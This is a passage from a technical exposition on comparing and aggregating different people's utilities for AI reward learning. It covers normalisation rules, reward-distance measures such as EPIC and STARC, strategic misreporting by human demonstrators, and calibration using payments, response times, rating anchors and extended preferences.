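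Removing an option can also change the result. In an example from *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, one person values X, Y and Z at 0, 1 and 3, and another values them at 0, 2 and 1. The variance rule picks Z. If X, which both rank last, turns out to be impossible, Y and Z tie.

The tie arises because, with only two options, all of these rules give everyone who has a preference the same gap, so the sum becomes a majority vote, which can cycle. Suppose one person ranks C over B over A, another ranks A over C over B, and a third ranks B over A over C. Given two options at a time, a normalised sum picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, proved that every rule of this kind can produce such cycles if it rescales the rewards separately for each decision.

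When a planner chooses between policies, the options are all the policies the environment allows, and the utilities are their expected returns. If the cleaning robot gets a hose that could flood the hall, Ann's range may grow fivefold, even though no one would ever order a flood. The variance rule and the rules that use an average also need a probability distribution over policies, which someone has to choose.

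Even the range can be hard to infer. We can compute a normalised return from noisy choices, even if β is unknown, but not from optimal behaviour. People also rarely demonstrate the outcomes they most want to avoid, so the worst outcome, which helps to set the scale, often has the least evidence.

### Axioms for the range rule

Normalisation avoids Arrow's and Sen's results by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argued in *Relative Utilitarianism* that any meaningful comparison between people requires giving it up. To learn that Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Bob prefers B to A, we have to know how each of them ranks A and B against other options. They weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the group's ranking respond to the intensity of people's preferences, and proved that only the range rule, which they called *relative utilitarianism*,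 satisfies the weakened conditions. Schlag (2023) also defends a role for context, and allows the group's ranking to depend on the list of options and on preferences about options outside it.

A simpler derivation comes from Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. They ask how society trades one person's interests against another's. Suppose society would accept a one-point drop in the probability of Ann's best outcome, with her worst outcome becoming one point more likely, in return for the opposite shift for Bob. The rate of exchange between them is then 1. Börgers and Choo impose four conditions:

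1. Society prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. By Harsanyi's theorem, it then maximises a weighted sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, but the weights may depend on everyone's preferences.
2. The rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own two preferences. With at least three people, each person's weight can then depend only on that person's preferences, which rules out extra weight for unusual tastes.
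3. Call an option redundant if each person regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the other options. A change in which lotteries they consider equivalent to it must not affect the rate. If the possible preferences are varied enough, the weights then cannot depend on preferences at all.
4. Society treats everyone alike, so the weights are equal.

Unlike the alternatives, the range rule satisfies the condition on redundant options. A redundant option lies between each person's best and worst options, so adding it never changes the range, but it does change the average and the variance. D is not redundant, because no lottery over A, B and C gives Ann a value as low as D's −4, so the axioms permit D to change the outcome.

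Börgers and Choo's proof requires more than six times as many options as people and excludes cases where two people have identical preferences. They offer the axioms as a possible description of how a planner behaves, and don't argue that a planner should behave that way. They also note that an example in Dhillon and Mertens's paper contradicts the paper's claim that a weak monotonicity axiom implies the second condition.

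The equal weights come from conditions that prevent a person's weight from depending on who they are or what they prefer. If Ann has more at stake than Bob, the planner cannot account for it. Karni and Weymark, who give a newer set of axioms, describe comparing 0-to-1 utilities as a normative assumption and do not claim it is the only way to measure strength of preference. In Caradonna and Raines's theory, the range rule corresponds to one choice of common unit, and Harsanyi's sum of lottery utilities to another.

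### Equal say and the variance rule

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for the variance rule. They mostly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same problem arises for several people with different utilities. Their standard is *equal say*, which means that theories a person finds equally credible should have equal influence on that person's decisions.

The best-minus-average and unit-sum rules fail this standard. Ann's utilities for four options are 1, 0.6, 0 and −4, and a mirror-image person's are −1, −0.6, 0 and 4. The gap between any two options is the same size for both people, but in the opposite direction. Ann's best option is only 1.6 above her average, while the other person's is 3.4 above, so the best-minus-average rule gives Ann more than twice the weight. The unit-sum rule has the opposite bias. The range and variance rules give both people equal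 weight.

The range rule gives too much weight to people who sort options into two groups. In the paper's example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that forbids all lying and makes few other distinctions. Giving both theories the same range makes one lie as bad under the second theory as the worst possible world is under the first. The rule therefore forbids Sophie from lying to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. The variance rule gives the two-group theory less weight, because a theory that puts many options at each extreme has a large variance for its range.

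Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first treats a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. The functions that are indifferent between all options form a line, and a person on that line has no influence on a sum. Influence can then be measured by the distance to the line. The nearest point on it has the person's average utility as every coordinate, so the ordinary distance is

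√(Σₓ(uᵢ(x) − mᵢ)²) = √n·σᵢ.

Equal distances therefore mean equal variances, but other definitions of distance support other rules. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, equal say leads to the range rule. The paper prefers ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but concedes that this reason is not decisive.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose everyone else's total puts x ahead of y by an amount S that we cannot predict, and Ann prefers y by Δ. If we add her utility with a tiny weight p, she changes the decision only if S lies between 0 and pΔ. The probability of this is proportional to Δ, and she gains Δ when it happens, so her expected gain is proportional to Δ². The average of Δ² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of her utility. So to give everyone the same expected gain from a little extra weight, we must give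 everyone's utility the same variance. The proof assumes that we have no prior reason to expect one option to do better than another, and that options are drawn independently. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we equalise the average size of Δ instead.

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three authors, but *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that they found no clear winner among rules that rescale each utility function separately. A follow-up, *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, gives a different reason to care about the gap between best and average. This gap is the most utility that an agent would give up to learn its own utility function, since it would otherwise have to choose at random.

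Armstrong considers a single agent that is unsure of its own utility and has nobody to bargain with. A reward learner is in the same position when it averages several candidate rewards for one person. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example in which A is worth 0, B is worth 1, and C is worth either 2 or 10 with equal probability. C is worth 6 on average, so a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A is worth 1.2, which beats B. If we instead fix C at 1 and keep A at 0, B is worth either 0.5 or 0.1. Its average of 0.3 now beats the lottery's 0.2. The better choice therefore depends on whether we fix B or C at 1, even though the agent's uncertainty is the same.

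### When one person has more at stake

Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 has been proposed many times, and *Fair Utilitarianism* observes that critics have attacked the idea almost as often. The obvious objection is that some people have more at stake than others. Suppose Carol and Dan must choose between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Dan slightly prefers Thai food, but Carol has an allergy that makes it dangerous for her. If we normalise over the two restaurants, each person's preferred restaurant gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the restaurants tie.

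Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply by normalising over a much larger set, all the decisions that might come up. They would give each reward the same expected variance over this set, weighting each decision by how likely it was before any evidence came in. The choice of restaurant then takes up a large part of Carol's scale and very little of Dan's. Fixing the reference set also prevents the cycles and makes adding a single option less disruptive. If the set contains D and an option worth 0.2 to Ann and −4 to Bob, Ann's and Bob's rewards both have a range of 5 and B wins again.

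This requires us to know how each option compares with everything that could ever be on offer. The authors accept this because they want a criterion for the right decision, and they leave open how to apply it. Their reply also still assumes that two people have equal stakes, now measured over the whole reference set, so someone who cares intensely about many things counts no more than someone who cares mildly about all of them.

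One could also defend such a rule by arguing that people's stakes differ but fairness requires equal influence, so that nobody dominates a group by having extreme preferences. Or one could argue that there is no fact about whose stakes are larger, but a group still needs some convention. The three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how utilities really compare. The question matters to a planner who wants to maximise average utility, because the sum of normalised utilities measures that target only if they match people's actual stakes, and otherwise normalisation is closer to a voting system.

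The voting interpretation suits some applications well. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. Each result was a profile of six objectives, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list, each scaled from 0 to 1. An algorithm estimated each participant's weights on the objectives from about 40 comparisons. The researchers scaled each participant's weights to sum to 1, then averaged them across participants. Life years gained had the highest average weight, 0.37. In simulations, a policy trained on the average weights reached 95% of the value achievable with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US system.

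When each participant's weights sum to 1, the gap in score between a profile that is best on all six objectives and one that is worst on all six is the same for everyone. This is the range rule applied to a fixed set of hypothetical profiles, so a newly feasible allocation policy cannot change anyone's influence. Equal influence is also easier to defend here than it would be for personal gains and losses, because the participants were judging what the system should do for patients.

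The choice of rule still affects the average. Zilberstein and colleagues also use weights whose squares sum to 1, and they rightly treat the two versions as equivalent for any one person. But averaging the second version instead would have multiplied the influence of a participant who cared equally about all six objectives by about 2.4, relative to one who cared about a single objective.

### Rewards that arrive step by step

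If an engineer normalises the reward function itself, instead of the returns of whole policies, potential shaping can change the result. The cleaning robot's original rewards were 2, −1 and 10, a range of 11. The shaped rewards were −3, 12 and −10, a range of 22. Dividing each reward function by its range would give the shaped version half the weight of the original, although both lead to the same behaviour.

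Researchers who compare reward functions have developed ways to remove shaping first. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, which starts by putting each reward into a *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E averages over random states S and S′ and a random action A, drawn from distributions the analyst picks. If R contains the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first two terms in the bracket contribute −γΦ(s′) + Φ(s), which cancels the shaping term. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the remainder as γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which is zero when S and S′ have the same distribution. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation subtracts each reward's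 mean and divides by its standard deviation, so EPIC has a built-in variance rule.

According to *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), EPIC is usually used to benchmark algorithms and evaluate learned rewards. Ignoring scale is an advantage there, but when rewards are added, scale determines each person's weight. An engineer who adds standardised canonical rewards therefore assumes that everyone's rewards vary equally over the chosen distribution of steps.

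That distribution can include steps that never happen. The robot has three states, so there are nine possible pairs of starting and next states, but only three can occur in its task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside the data that trained them, where their values are inaccurate.

EPIC also does not remove differences due to S′-redistribution. Bob's reward for a trip to the kitchen could be 1 whether or not the door opens, or 3 if it opens and −7 if it doesn't. Both fit the same behaviour, but the second varies more, so normalising it would give him less weight. This gap also causes problems when EPIC is used to compare rewards. *STARC* (2023), by Skalse and colleagues, proves that no distance of EPIC's type is *sound*, so a small distance between two rewards does not guarantee that a policy chosen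 for one does well under the other.

STARC's own distances use a canonical form that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, and then divide by a *norm*, a measure of the overall size of the result. One such form fixes a reference policy, computes the expected return V(s) it earns from each state, and replaces the reward of each action by

expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose that in the hall the reference policy stops or enters the kitchen with equal probability. Under the original rewards, V is 10 in the kitchen and 5 in the hall, so the reward for stopping becomes 2 − 5 = −3, for entering the kitchen −1 + 9 − 5 = 3, and for cleaning 0. Under the shaped rewards, V is −10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, but the three results are the same. Dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, 4.24, gives −0.71, 0.71 and 0 for both versions and any positive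 multiple of either.

In a one-step choice with a reference policy that picks at random, this procedure subtracts a person's average utility and divides by √n·σᵢ. This is the variance rule again, so adding the results would require the same assumption of equal stakes. In longer tasks, the norm also counts actions in states that the robot may rarely visit. If Ann had strong feelings about what the robot does in a cellar it never enters, her rewards everywhere else would shrink, just as they did when D was added to the list.

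### What people gain by misreporting

If rewards are summed without normalisation, people can gain influence by exaggerating. The person who values X, Y and Z at 0, 2 and 1 can report 0, 2,000 and 1,000 and get Y instead of Z. People who train a reward model do not report utilities directly, but they can get a similar effect by always choosing the same way, since fitting a Bradley–Terry model to more consistent choices produces larger gaps between rewards. Any of the rules above removes the advantage of multiplying all one's utilities by the same factor.

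People can still gain by misreporting the shape of their utilities. With D on the list, the range rule picks C, which is worth 0 to Ann. If she claims that D is no worse for her than C, her reported utilities for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The sums become 1, 1.1, 1 and 0.2, so the rule picks B, which is worth 0.6 to her. The same lie works under the variance rule. It also leaves the planner believing that D, which is worth −4 to Ann, is harmless. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying, unless it makes someone a dictator.

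Fickinger and colleagues tested whether demonstrators can exploit a learner in the same way. Two simulated people, A and B, each gave one demonstration in a grid of 30 squares with three kinds of feature. A standard maximum-entropy method inferred one reward from the pooled demonstrations, and a robot then optimised it. B's true weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. B did best by demonstrating honestly when A cared only about the first feature, but gained by exaggerating their preferences when A cared only about the third.

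The method matches the average features of the demonstrations, so the second person can choose features that pull the average towards their own ideal. If their ideal contains 10 units of some feature and the other demonstration contains none, they can show 20 to bring the average to 10. The experiment pooled the data without normalising each person's reward. However, rescaling alone would not correct for overacting, because overacting changes the mix of features shown.

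People lose reward when they demonstrate dishonestly, because they receive the reward of the options they choose, but they lose nothing by reporting dishonestly. Fickinger and colleagues used this in a game where people repeatedly choose from a set of options and receive the reward of each choice. Afterwards the robot takes the option that is the most frequent choice of the largest number of people. To hide a favourite, a person must pick something else in at least half of T rounds. If every other option is worse by at least ε, they lose at least εT/2 in reward. The lie can gain them at most C, the highest possible utility, so honesty is best whenever T exceeds 2C/ε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 20 rounds.

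Even when people honestly choose their favourite options, those choices reveal little about the sum of their utilities. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with several people, a robot that learns only from optimal choices can lose a fixed amount of total utility in every round, however long it watches. They therefore designed a procedure that gets people to reveal their whole ranking, mainly by refusing to carry out a choice that the same person has made before. With M options, its distortion is at most of order √(M log M). This bound depends on the unit-sum rule, which assumes that each person's utilities over the options add up to 1. If one person's total could be a thousand times another's, rankings would not reveal the difference, and no such bound would hold.

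Payments can also encourage honesty. Fickinger and colleagues mention the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. Reporting truthfully is then each person's best strategy, provided that everyone's utility rises one for one with money, a condition that already makes money the common unit.

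## Calibrating by an outside measurement

Normalisation gives everyone equal stakes by stipulation. To find out whether Bob stands to gain more than Ann, we would have to compare both their scales with something outside them, as melting ice and boiling water let us compare two thermometers. Researchers have proposed money, the time people take to choose, reference points on a rating scale, and the judgment of someone who imagines living each person's life. List likens the problem to translating between languages and argues that evidence alone cannot settle it. We can settle it without being arbitrary if we assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, or give certain states of affairs a set moral significance. All of these proposals need such an assumption, and some assumptions are more plausible than others.

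### A transfer as the common unit

Caradonna and Raines start from a familiar case in economics. There are two goods, and person s has the utility

uˢ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + vˢ(x₂),

where x₁ is an amount of money, x₂ is an amount of the other good, and the function vˢ can differ from person to person. Economists call such a utility *quasilinear*. An extra t dollars raises everyone's utility by t, so a utility gap of t means the same for everyone, namely that the better option is worth t dollars more.

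Suppose Ann would pay up to $10 to get A instead of C, and $6 to get B instead of C. Bob would pay $30 to get C instead of A, and $15 to get B instead of A. In dollars, Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 15 and 30. The sums are 10, 21 and 30, so C has the highest total. These numbers fit both people's lottery choices as well as the original ones did, but the dollar amounts also show that Bob's scale should be three times as large relative to Ann's.

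The unit need not be a physical good. Caradonna and Raines allow any family of changes φₜ to an outcome, as long as φ₀ changes nothing and making a change of size t and then one of size t′ is the same as making one of size t + t′. Such a transfer can measure a person's utility under two conditions. The person must always prefer more of it, and adding the same amount to two outcomes must never reverse the person's preference between them. Someone who prefers the bus when poor and a taxi when rich violates the second condition for money. If both conditions hold, the person has a utility function with

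u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

The unit then removes the unknown multiplier and determines the utility function up to an added constant, the offset. If Ann is indifferent between y and "x plus t units", every utility function in this unit must give y a utility exactly t higher than x. When no single transfer leads from x to y, a chain of transfers and indifferences also fixes the difference between them.

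Caradonna and Raines proved that d'Aspremont and Gevers's characterisation of utilitarianism still holds when a rule has to handle only utilities for which one transfer can serve as everybody's unit. A planner who accepts the characterisation's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by the sum of these utilities. The theory establishes when a planner can treat utilities as having one unit without contradiction, but Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the numbers measure what people feel. A dollar can qualify as the common unit even if it brings Ann ten times as much satisfaction as it brings Bob.

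A common unit requires that at every outcome there is some change everyone likes. If Ann and Bob are only dividing a fixed sum of money, no such change exists, so they have no common unit. Other groups have more than one possible unit. Over lotteries on A, B and C, for example, Ann and Bob can both gain if we move probability from A and C to the compromise B. On the original scales, where Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0 and Bob's are 0, 0.5 and 1, their gains depend on how much probability we take from A and how much from C, so different shifts can give different units.

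| Probability moved to B | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Bob's weight if the two gains count equally | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points from A, 7 from C | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.13 | A |
| 10 points from A, 8.2 from C | 0.0092 | 0.0090 | 1.02 | B |
| 10 points from A, 9 from C | 0.014 | 0.005 | 2.8 | C |

Each row gives a valid common unit, because both people want the change. But each unit makes a different option win, and the preferences are no basis for choosing one unit over another. Caradonna and Raines accept that this choice requires further economic or moral considerations.

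The choice of unit can even determine whether the planner should add utilities or their logarithms. Suppose everyone agrees on the worst prize, and we give it a utility of zero. We can then define a transfer of size t as multiplying the probability of every other prize by eᵗ and lowering the probability of the worst prize to compensate. This multiplies each person's expected utility by eᵗ, so its logarithm rises by t. In this unit, the planner should add logarithms, which is the same as maximising the product of people's expected utilities. Economists call this rule the Nash social welfare function.

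### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum, who argued that choice rates confuse obvious improvements with important ones, used money to measure importance directly. Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgments about pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only marking the better answer. If w is the stated amount for moving from answer y to answer y′, training makes

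(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

as small as possible on average, so the gap in reward should match the payment.

On held-out pairs, this method's error in predicting the payments was 56% lower than that of a Bradley–Terry model fit only to the choices. Training on payments gave this method an advantage, but it could not have done so much better if the amounts had been noise.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared the two kinds of data for tuning language models. The baseline was *direct preference optimisation*, which fits the Bradley–Terry model by adjusting the language model without a separate reward model. In one experiment, the algorithm chose a blend of two models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which model was better overall. In another, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset.

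| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the model the labeller preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Tuned model favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the improvement is mainly one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
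| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments hardly changed how often the tuned model favoured the right answer, but it did better on pairs that labellers cared about and worse on matters of style. Both versions were weak models. Whitfill and Slocum also report a 50% gain in reward from another experiment, but that experiment used simulated preferences.

Whitfill and Slocum interpret the labels as evidence of a single preference, the developer's, and do not use them to compare people. Before training, they divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which is the variance rule again. If Carol's amounts are typically ten times Dan's, the division removes the difference, whether Carol is richer, cares more or just likes large numbers. No two labellers judged the same pair in the training data, and on a small separate set they agreed about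 67% of the time. The amounts were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly, but if the undivided amounts determined whose wishes counted most, labellers could exaggerate without paying anything.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

Without that division, the payments would be in a common unit, but equal payments need not represent equal gains in well-being. People tend to meet their most pressing needs first, so an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call it "highly implausible" that an extra dollar adds the same well-being regardless of a person's wealth. If well-being rose with the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to someone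 with $20,000 as to someone with $100,000. A $10 offer from the poorer person would then represent the same gain as a $50 offer from the richer one. We could correct payments this way, but the logarithm is itself an assumption about how different people's well-being compares.

*Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2026) gives an example with three fans and one ticket to each of three football matches. The first fan values the tickets at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, the second at $100, $40 and $20, and the third at $20, $30 and $50. The third fan gets the ticket to the third match. The other two both want the first match most. Maximizing the total dollar value gives that ticket to the first fan, who may simply be richer, because the first fan values it $500 more than the ticket to the second match, while the second fan values it only $60 more.

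Gerasimou's alternative uses only how each fan ranks improvements. Moving from the second match to the first is a bigger improvement than moving from the third to the second for the fan with the low valuations ($60 against $20), but a smaller one for the other fan ($500 against $700). The fan with the low valuations therefore gets the ticket for the first match. This method doesn't require people to put numbers on their preferences, but it assumes that an improvement ranked high by one person matters more than an improvement ranked lower by another. With more than three people and tickets, its comparisons can form a cycle that leaves no best allocation.

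Dollar values can mislead a planner even when everyone faces the same prices. Caradonna and Raines compare taxes on two goods that would raise the same small amount of revenue. Two households each have an income of 1 and spend 20% and 50% of it on good 1. A third has an income of 2 and spends 80% of it on good 1. If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the total loss is 0.65 from taxing good 1 and 0.88 from good 2, so the planner taxes good 1. Economists often use *money-metric utility* instead, which is the income a household would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is. At the example's reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the planner taxes good 2. The money-metric sum gives more weight to the richer household, which buys most of good 1. Caradonna and Raines show that these utilities have no common unit in their sense,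 although all are in dollars.

### How long people take to choose

People usually decide faster when one option is much better for them. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Let a be the height of the threshold and v the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option. The larger the utility gap, the larger v is. If the fluctuations have a standard size,

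P(better option) = σ(2av) and average decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av),

where tanh(av) rises towards 1 as av grows. With a = 1, the model predicts the following:

| v | Chance of picking the worse option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 0.17 |

We can hardly distinguish the last two rows from choices alone, since we would need hundreds of thousands of choices to see a single mistake in the last row. But the average decision time halves between those rows, which we could detect by timing a modest number of choices.

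Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved a guarantee for this approach. For rewards that are linear in known features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner uses only choices, but polynomially when it also uses response times. Individual times are noisy, so they designed the loss function to limit how much small errors in the estimated average times affect the learned reward. The method therefore learns as fast as if it knew the average time for every question in advance. Experiments on preferences between images supported the theory.

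Response times do not put two people's utilities on one scale. Suppose Carol's evidence builds up at speed v = kΔ, where Δ is her utility gap and k is how quickly she turns a gap into evidence. If we double k and halve Δ, both formulas give the same result, so her choices and response times don't change. The factor k now plays the role of the inverse temperature β. Dan may also read faster than Carol, or need less evidence before he clicks. A glaring spelling error would also get a fast response, even if it mattered very little.

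Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid comparing speeds between people. They sort each annotator's own comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to reproduce that order, with larger reward gaps for faster choices. At the end of each list they add an anchor with a fixed gap of zero. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ (faster) and s₂ (slower), the probability of the observed order is

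e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂/(e^s₂ + 1).

The anchor contributes the 1 in each denominator and makes the model rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. With a single comparison, only the last factor remains, and it is the Bradley–Terry probability.

In simulations where some annotators were much faster than others, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match a standard Bradley–Terry fit. An alternative that assumed the same formula linked response time to reward for every annotator did worse than the standard fit, which shows that uncalibrated response times can harm the fit.

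Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The researchers suspect the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices. Using labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement is a pooled choice rate, so it has the same problem as any other choice rate when a minority has more at stake.

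Kaufmann and colleagues note that their method leaves the same ambiguities as Bradley–Terry. It fits one reward to all annotators and compares strengths only within each person's list, so it cannot show whether Carol's strongest preference is stronger than Dan's. Better timing data would improve estimates of each person's relative gaps, but would not show how one person's gaps compare in size with another's.

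### Ratings with shared anchors

People's ratings of their own satisfaction from 0 to 100 can't simply be added, because one person's 70 may be another's 50, and some people use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) corrects for these differences with *calibration questions*, which have the same objective answer for everyone.

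Suppose Ann and Bob rate how dark two grey circles are. Ann rates them 30 and 70, and Bob rates them 40 and 60. If both see the same shades, 40 of Ann's points correspond to 20 of Bob's. If both later report that a policy has raised their satisfaction by 10 points, Bob's gain should count twice as much as Ann's, provided they use the satisfaction scale the way they use the darkness scale.

The paper's correction has two parts. A *shifter* describes where people centre their answers, and a *stretcher* describes how widely they spread them. A sum over a fixed group needs only the stretcher, because the shifters cancel like any other offset. Estimating the stretcher requires at least two different reference points.

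Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers. These differences correlated with demographics, so they might not average out when a planner compares groups. The researchers also distinguish between habits that affect all of a person's answers and habits specific to one aspect of well-being. Questions about grey circles could reveal only the first kind.

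In other surveys, every respondent rates *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented people's situations. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* used them with older people in ten European countries and found that differences in how people used the scale explained much of the variation in the raw ratings. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) studied the citizens of Qatar, an unusually homogeneous group. Even among them, people from different social backgrounds used the scales for economic well-being and political influence differently, and ignoring this led to misleading conclusions.

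Vignettes work only if everyone understands the described situation in the same way and judges it by the standard they apply to themselves. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an FAQ page for survey researchers, compares them to external standards such as official turnout records for voting, or medical tests for self-reported health. No such standard exists for well-being. If Ann feels pain more intensely than Bob, she may also rate an invented patient as worse off than Bob does. The correction would then remove a real difference in feeling by treating it as a difference in how they use numbers.

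The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if the difference were the same in all directions, we could never discover it. Shared anchors correct for differences in how people report their feelings, so they help most if we can assume that the feelings themselves have a similar range.

Reward learning could use anchors as well. For some of the judgments Whitfill and Slocum collected, labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. If Carol and Dan used the same reference improvement, their answers would be in the same unit. But an improvement, unlike the shade of a circle, has no objective value that is the same for everyone. If fixing a medical error matters more to Carol than to Dan, using it as the unit would shrink all her other gains relative to his.

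### Imagining other people's lives

Another way to compare Ann's gain with Bob's is to ask someone who knows them both well. Harsanyi made this precise with *extended preferences*, which are preferences between lives, where each life specifies who you are as well as your circumstances. For example, someone might compare living as Ann, with Ann's tastes, under A with living as Bob, with Bob's tastes, under C.

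Suppose Erin imagines that she will live as Bob with probability q and as Ann otherwise, and must choose between A and C. Let g_A be what Ann gains from A over C, and g_B what Bob gains from C over A, both on Erin's scale. Erin is indifferent when

(1 − q)·g_A = q·g_B.

If this happens at q = 1/4, Bob's gain is three times Ann's. Harsanyi also required judges to accept other people's tastes, so when Erin imagines being Ann, she must rank lotteries as Ann does. Her utility for living as Ann is therefore a positive affine transformation of Ann's own. Erin's extended preferences supply the missing multiplier and constant for each person. If she had an equal chance of being anyone, she would rank options by average utility.

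Nobody can offer Erin the choice of being Ann or Bob, so her extended preferences cannot show up in her behaviour. Greaves and Lederman don't see this as a serious obstacle, because many ordinary preferences never lead to a choice. Arrow gives the example of a sick person who would prefer to be well but has no way to recover. They also point out that we readily understand the statement that someone would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

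The greater difficulty is that judges may disagree. Harsanyi believed that they would all share the same extended preferences if the lives they compared were described completely. He reasoned that people want different things because their upbringing and biology differ, so judges would have nothing left to disagree about once the lives included these causes. John Broome replied that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Erin may compare lives that include Ann's upbringing and Bob's, but her own upbringing still shapes how she ranks them. Greaves and Lederman likewise conclude that rational and fully informed judges could differ. Philippe Mongin found that such approaches generally lead to sums whose weights depend on the observer.

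Averaging the judges' answers does not solve the problem. Suppose Erin thinks one unit on Bob's original scale is worth three of Ann's, while Frank thinks it is worth a third of one of Ann's. The average is 1.67 of Ann's units, which makes C the winner. But if we instead measure Ann's unit in Bob's, the answers are a third and three, and the average is 1.67 of Bob's units. Bob's unit is then worth 1/1.67 = 0.6 of Ann's, which makes A the winner. The geometric mean is 1 either way and makes B the winner, but choosing it is another decision about how to aggregate. *Aggregating extended preferences* shows that combining the judges' rankings faces a problem related to Arrow's theorem, and recommends rules that give up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

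Greaves and Lederman also raise a problem for anyone who holds that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Depending on the details, comparisons based on extended preferences will either overrule people's preferences about their own lives, leave most pairs of people incomparable, or make the link between preferences and well-being implausibly indirect. They recommend looking for another basis for these comparisons.

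*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) revises Harsanyi's method and lets the judges differ. According to *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024), Adler's judges feel sympathy for a person instead of imagining that they are that person. This avoids puzzles such as how someone born in 1980 could imagine being born in the first century BC. Gandjour argues, however, that neither version measures how strong different people's preferences are. On this view, the ratios Harsanyi used to convert one person's utility into another's only put everyone on a uniform scale, much like a normalisation rule.

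Even complete agreement among judges might not reveal a true exchange rate. Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, consider two people who each estimate the other's utility. If Ann thinks one of Bob's units is worth three of hers, and Bob thinks one of hers is worth a third of his, they will agree on every comparison. They would agree just as completely if the rates were five and a fifth. Their judgments about which outcome benefits the pair more overall do not help, because if each person adds the two utilities, those judgments are consistent with any such pair of rates.

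Two people may agree only because one adopted the other's opinion. Narens and Luce suggest that comparisons feel factual because people who live closely together, such as spouses, increasingly agree on them. A planner who only needs a rate that everyone accepts could still use a rate agreed on in this way. But the agreement is weak evidence of who gains more unless the judges reached it independently.

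### When a society's choices reveal the scale

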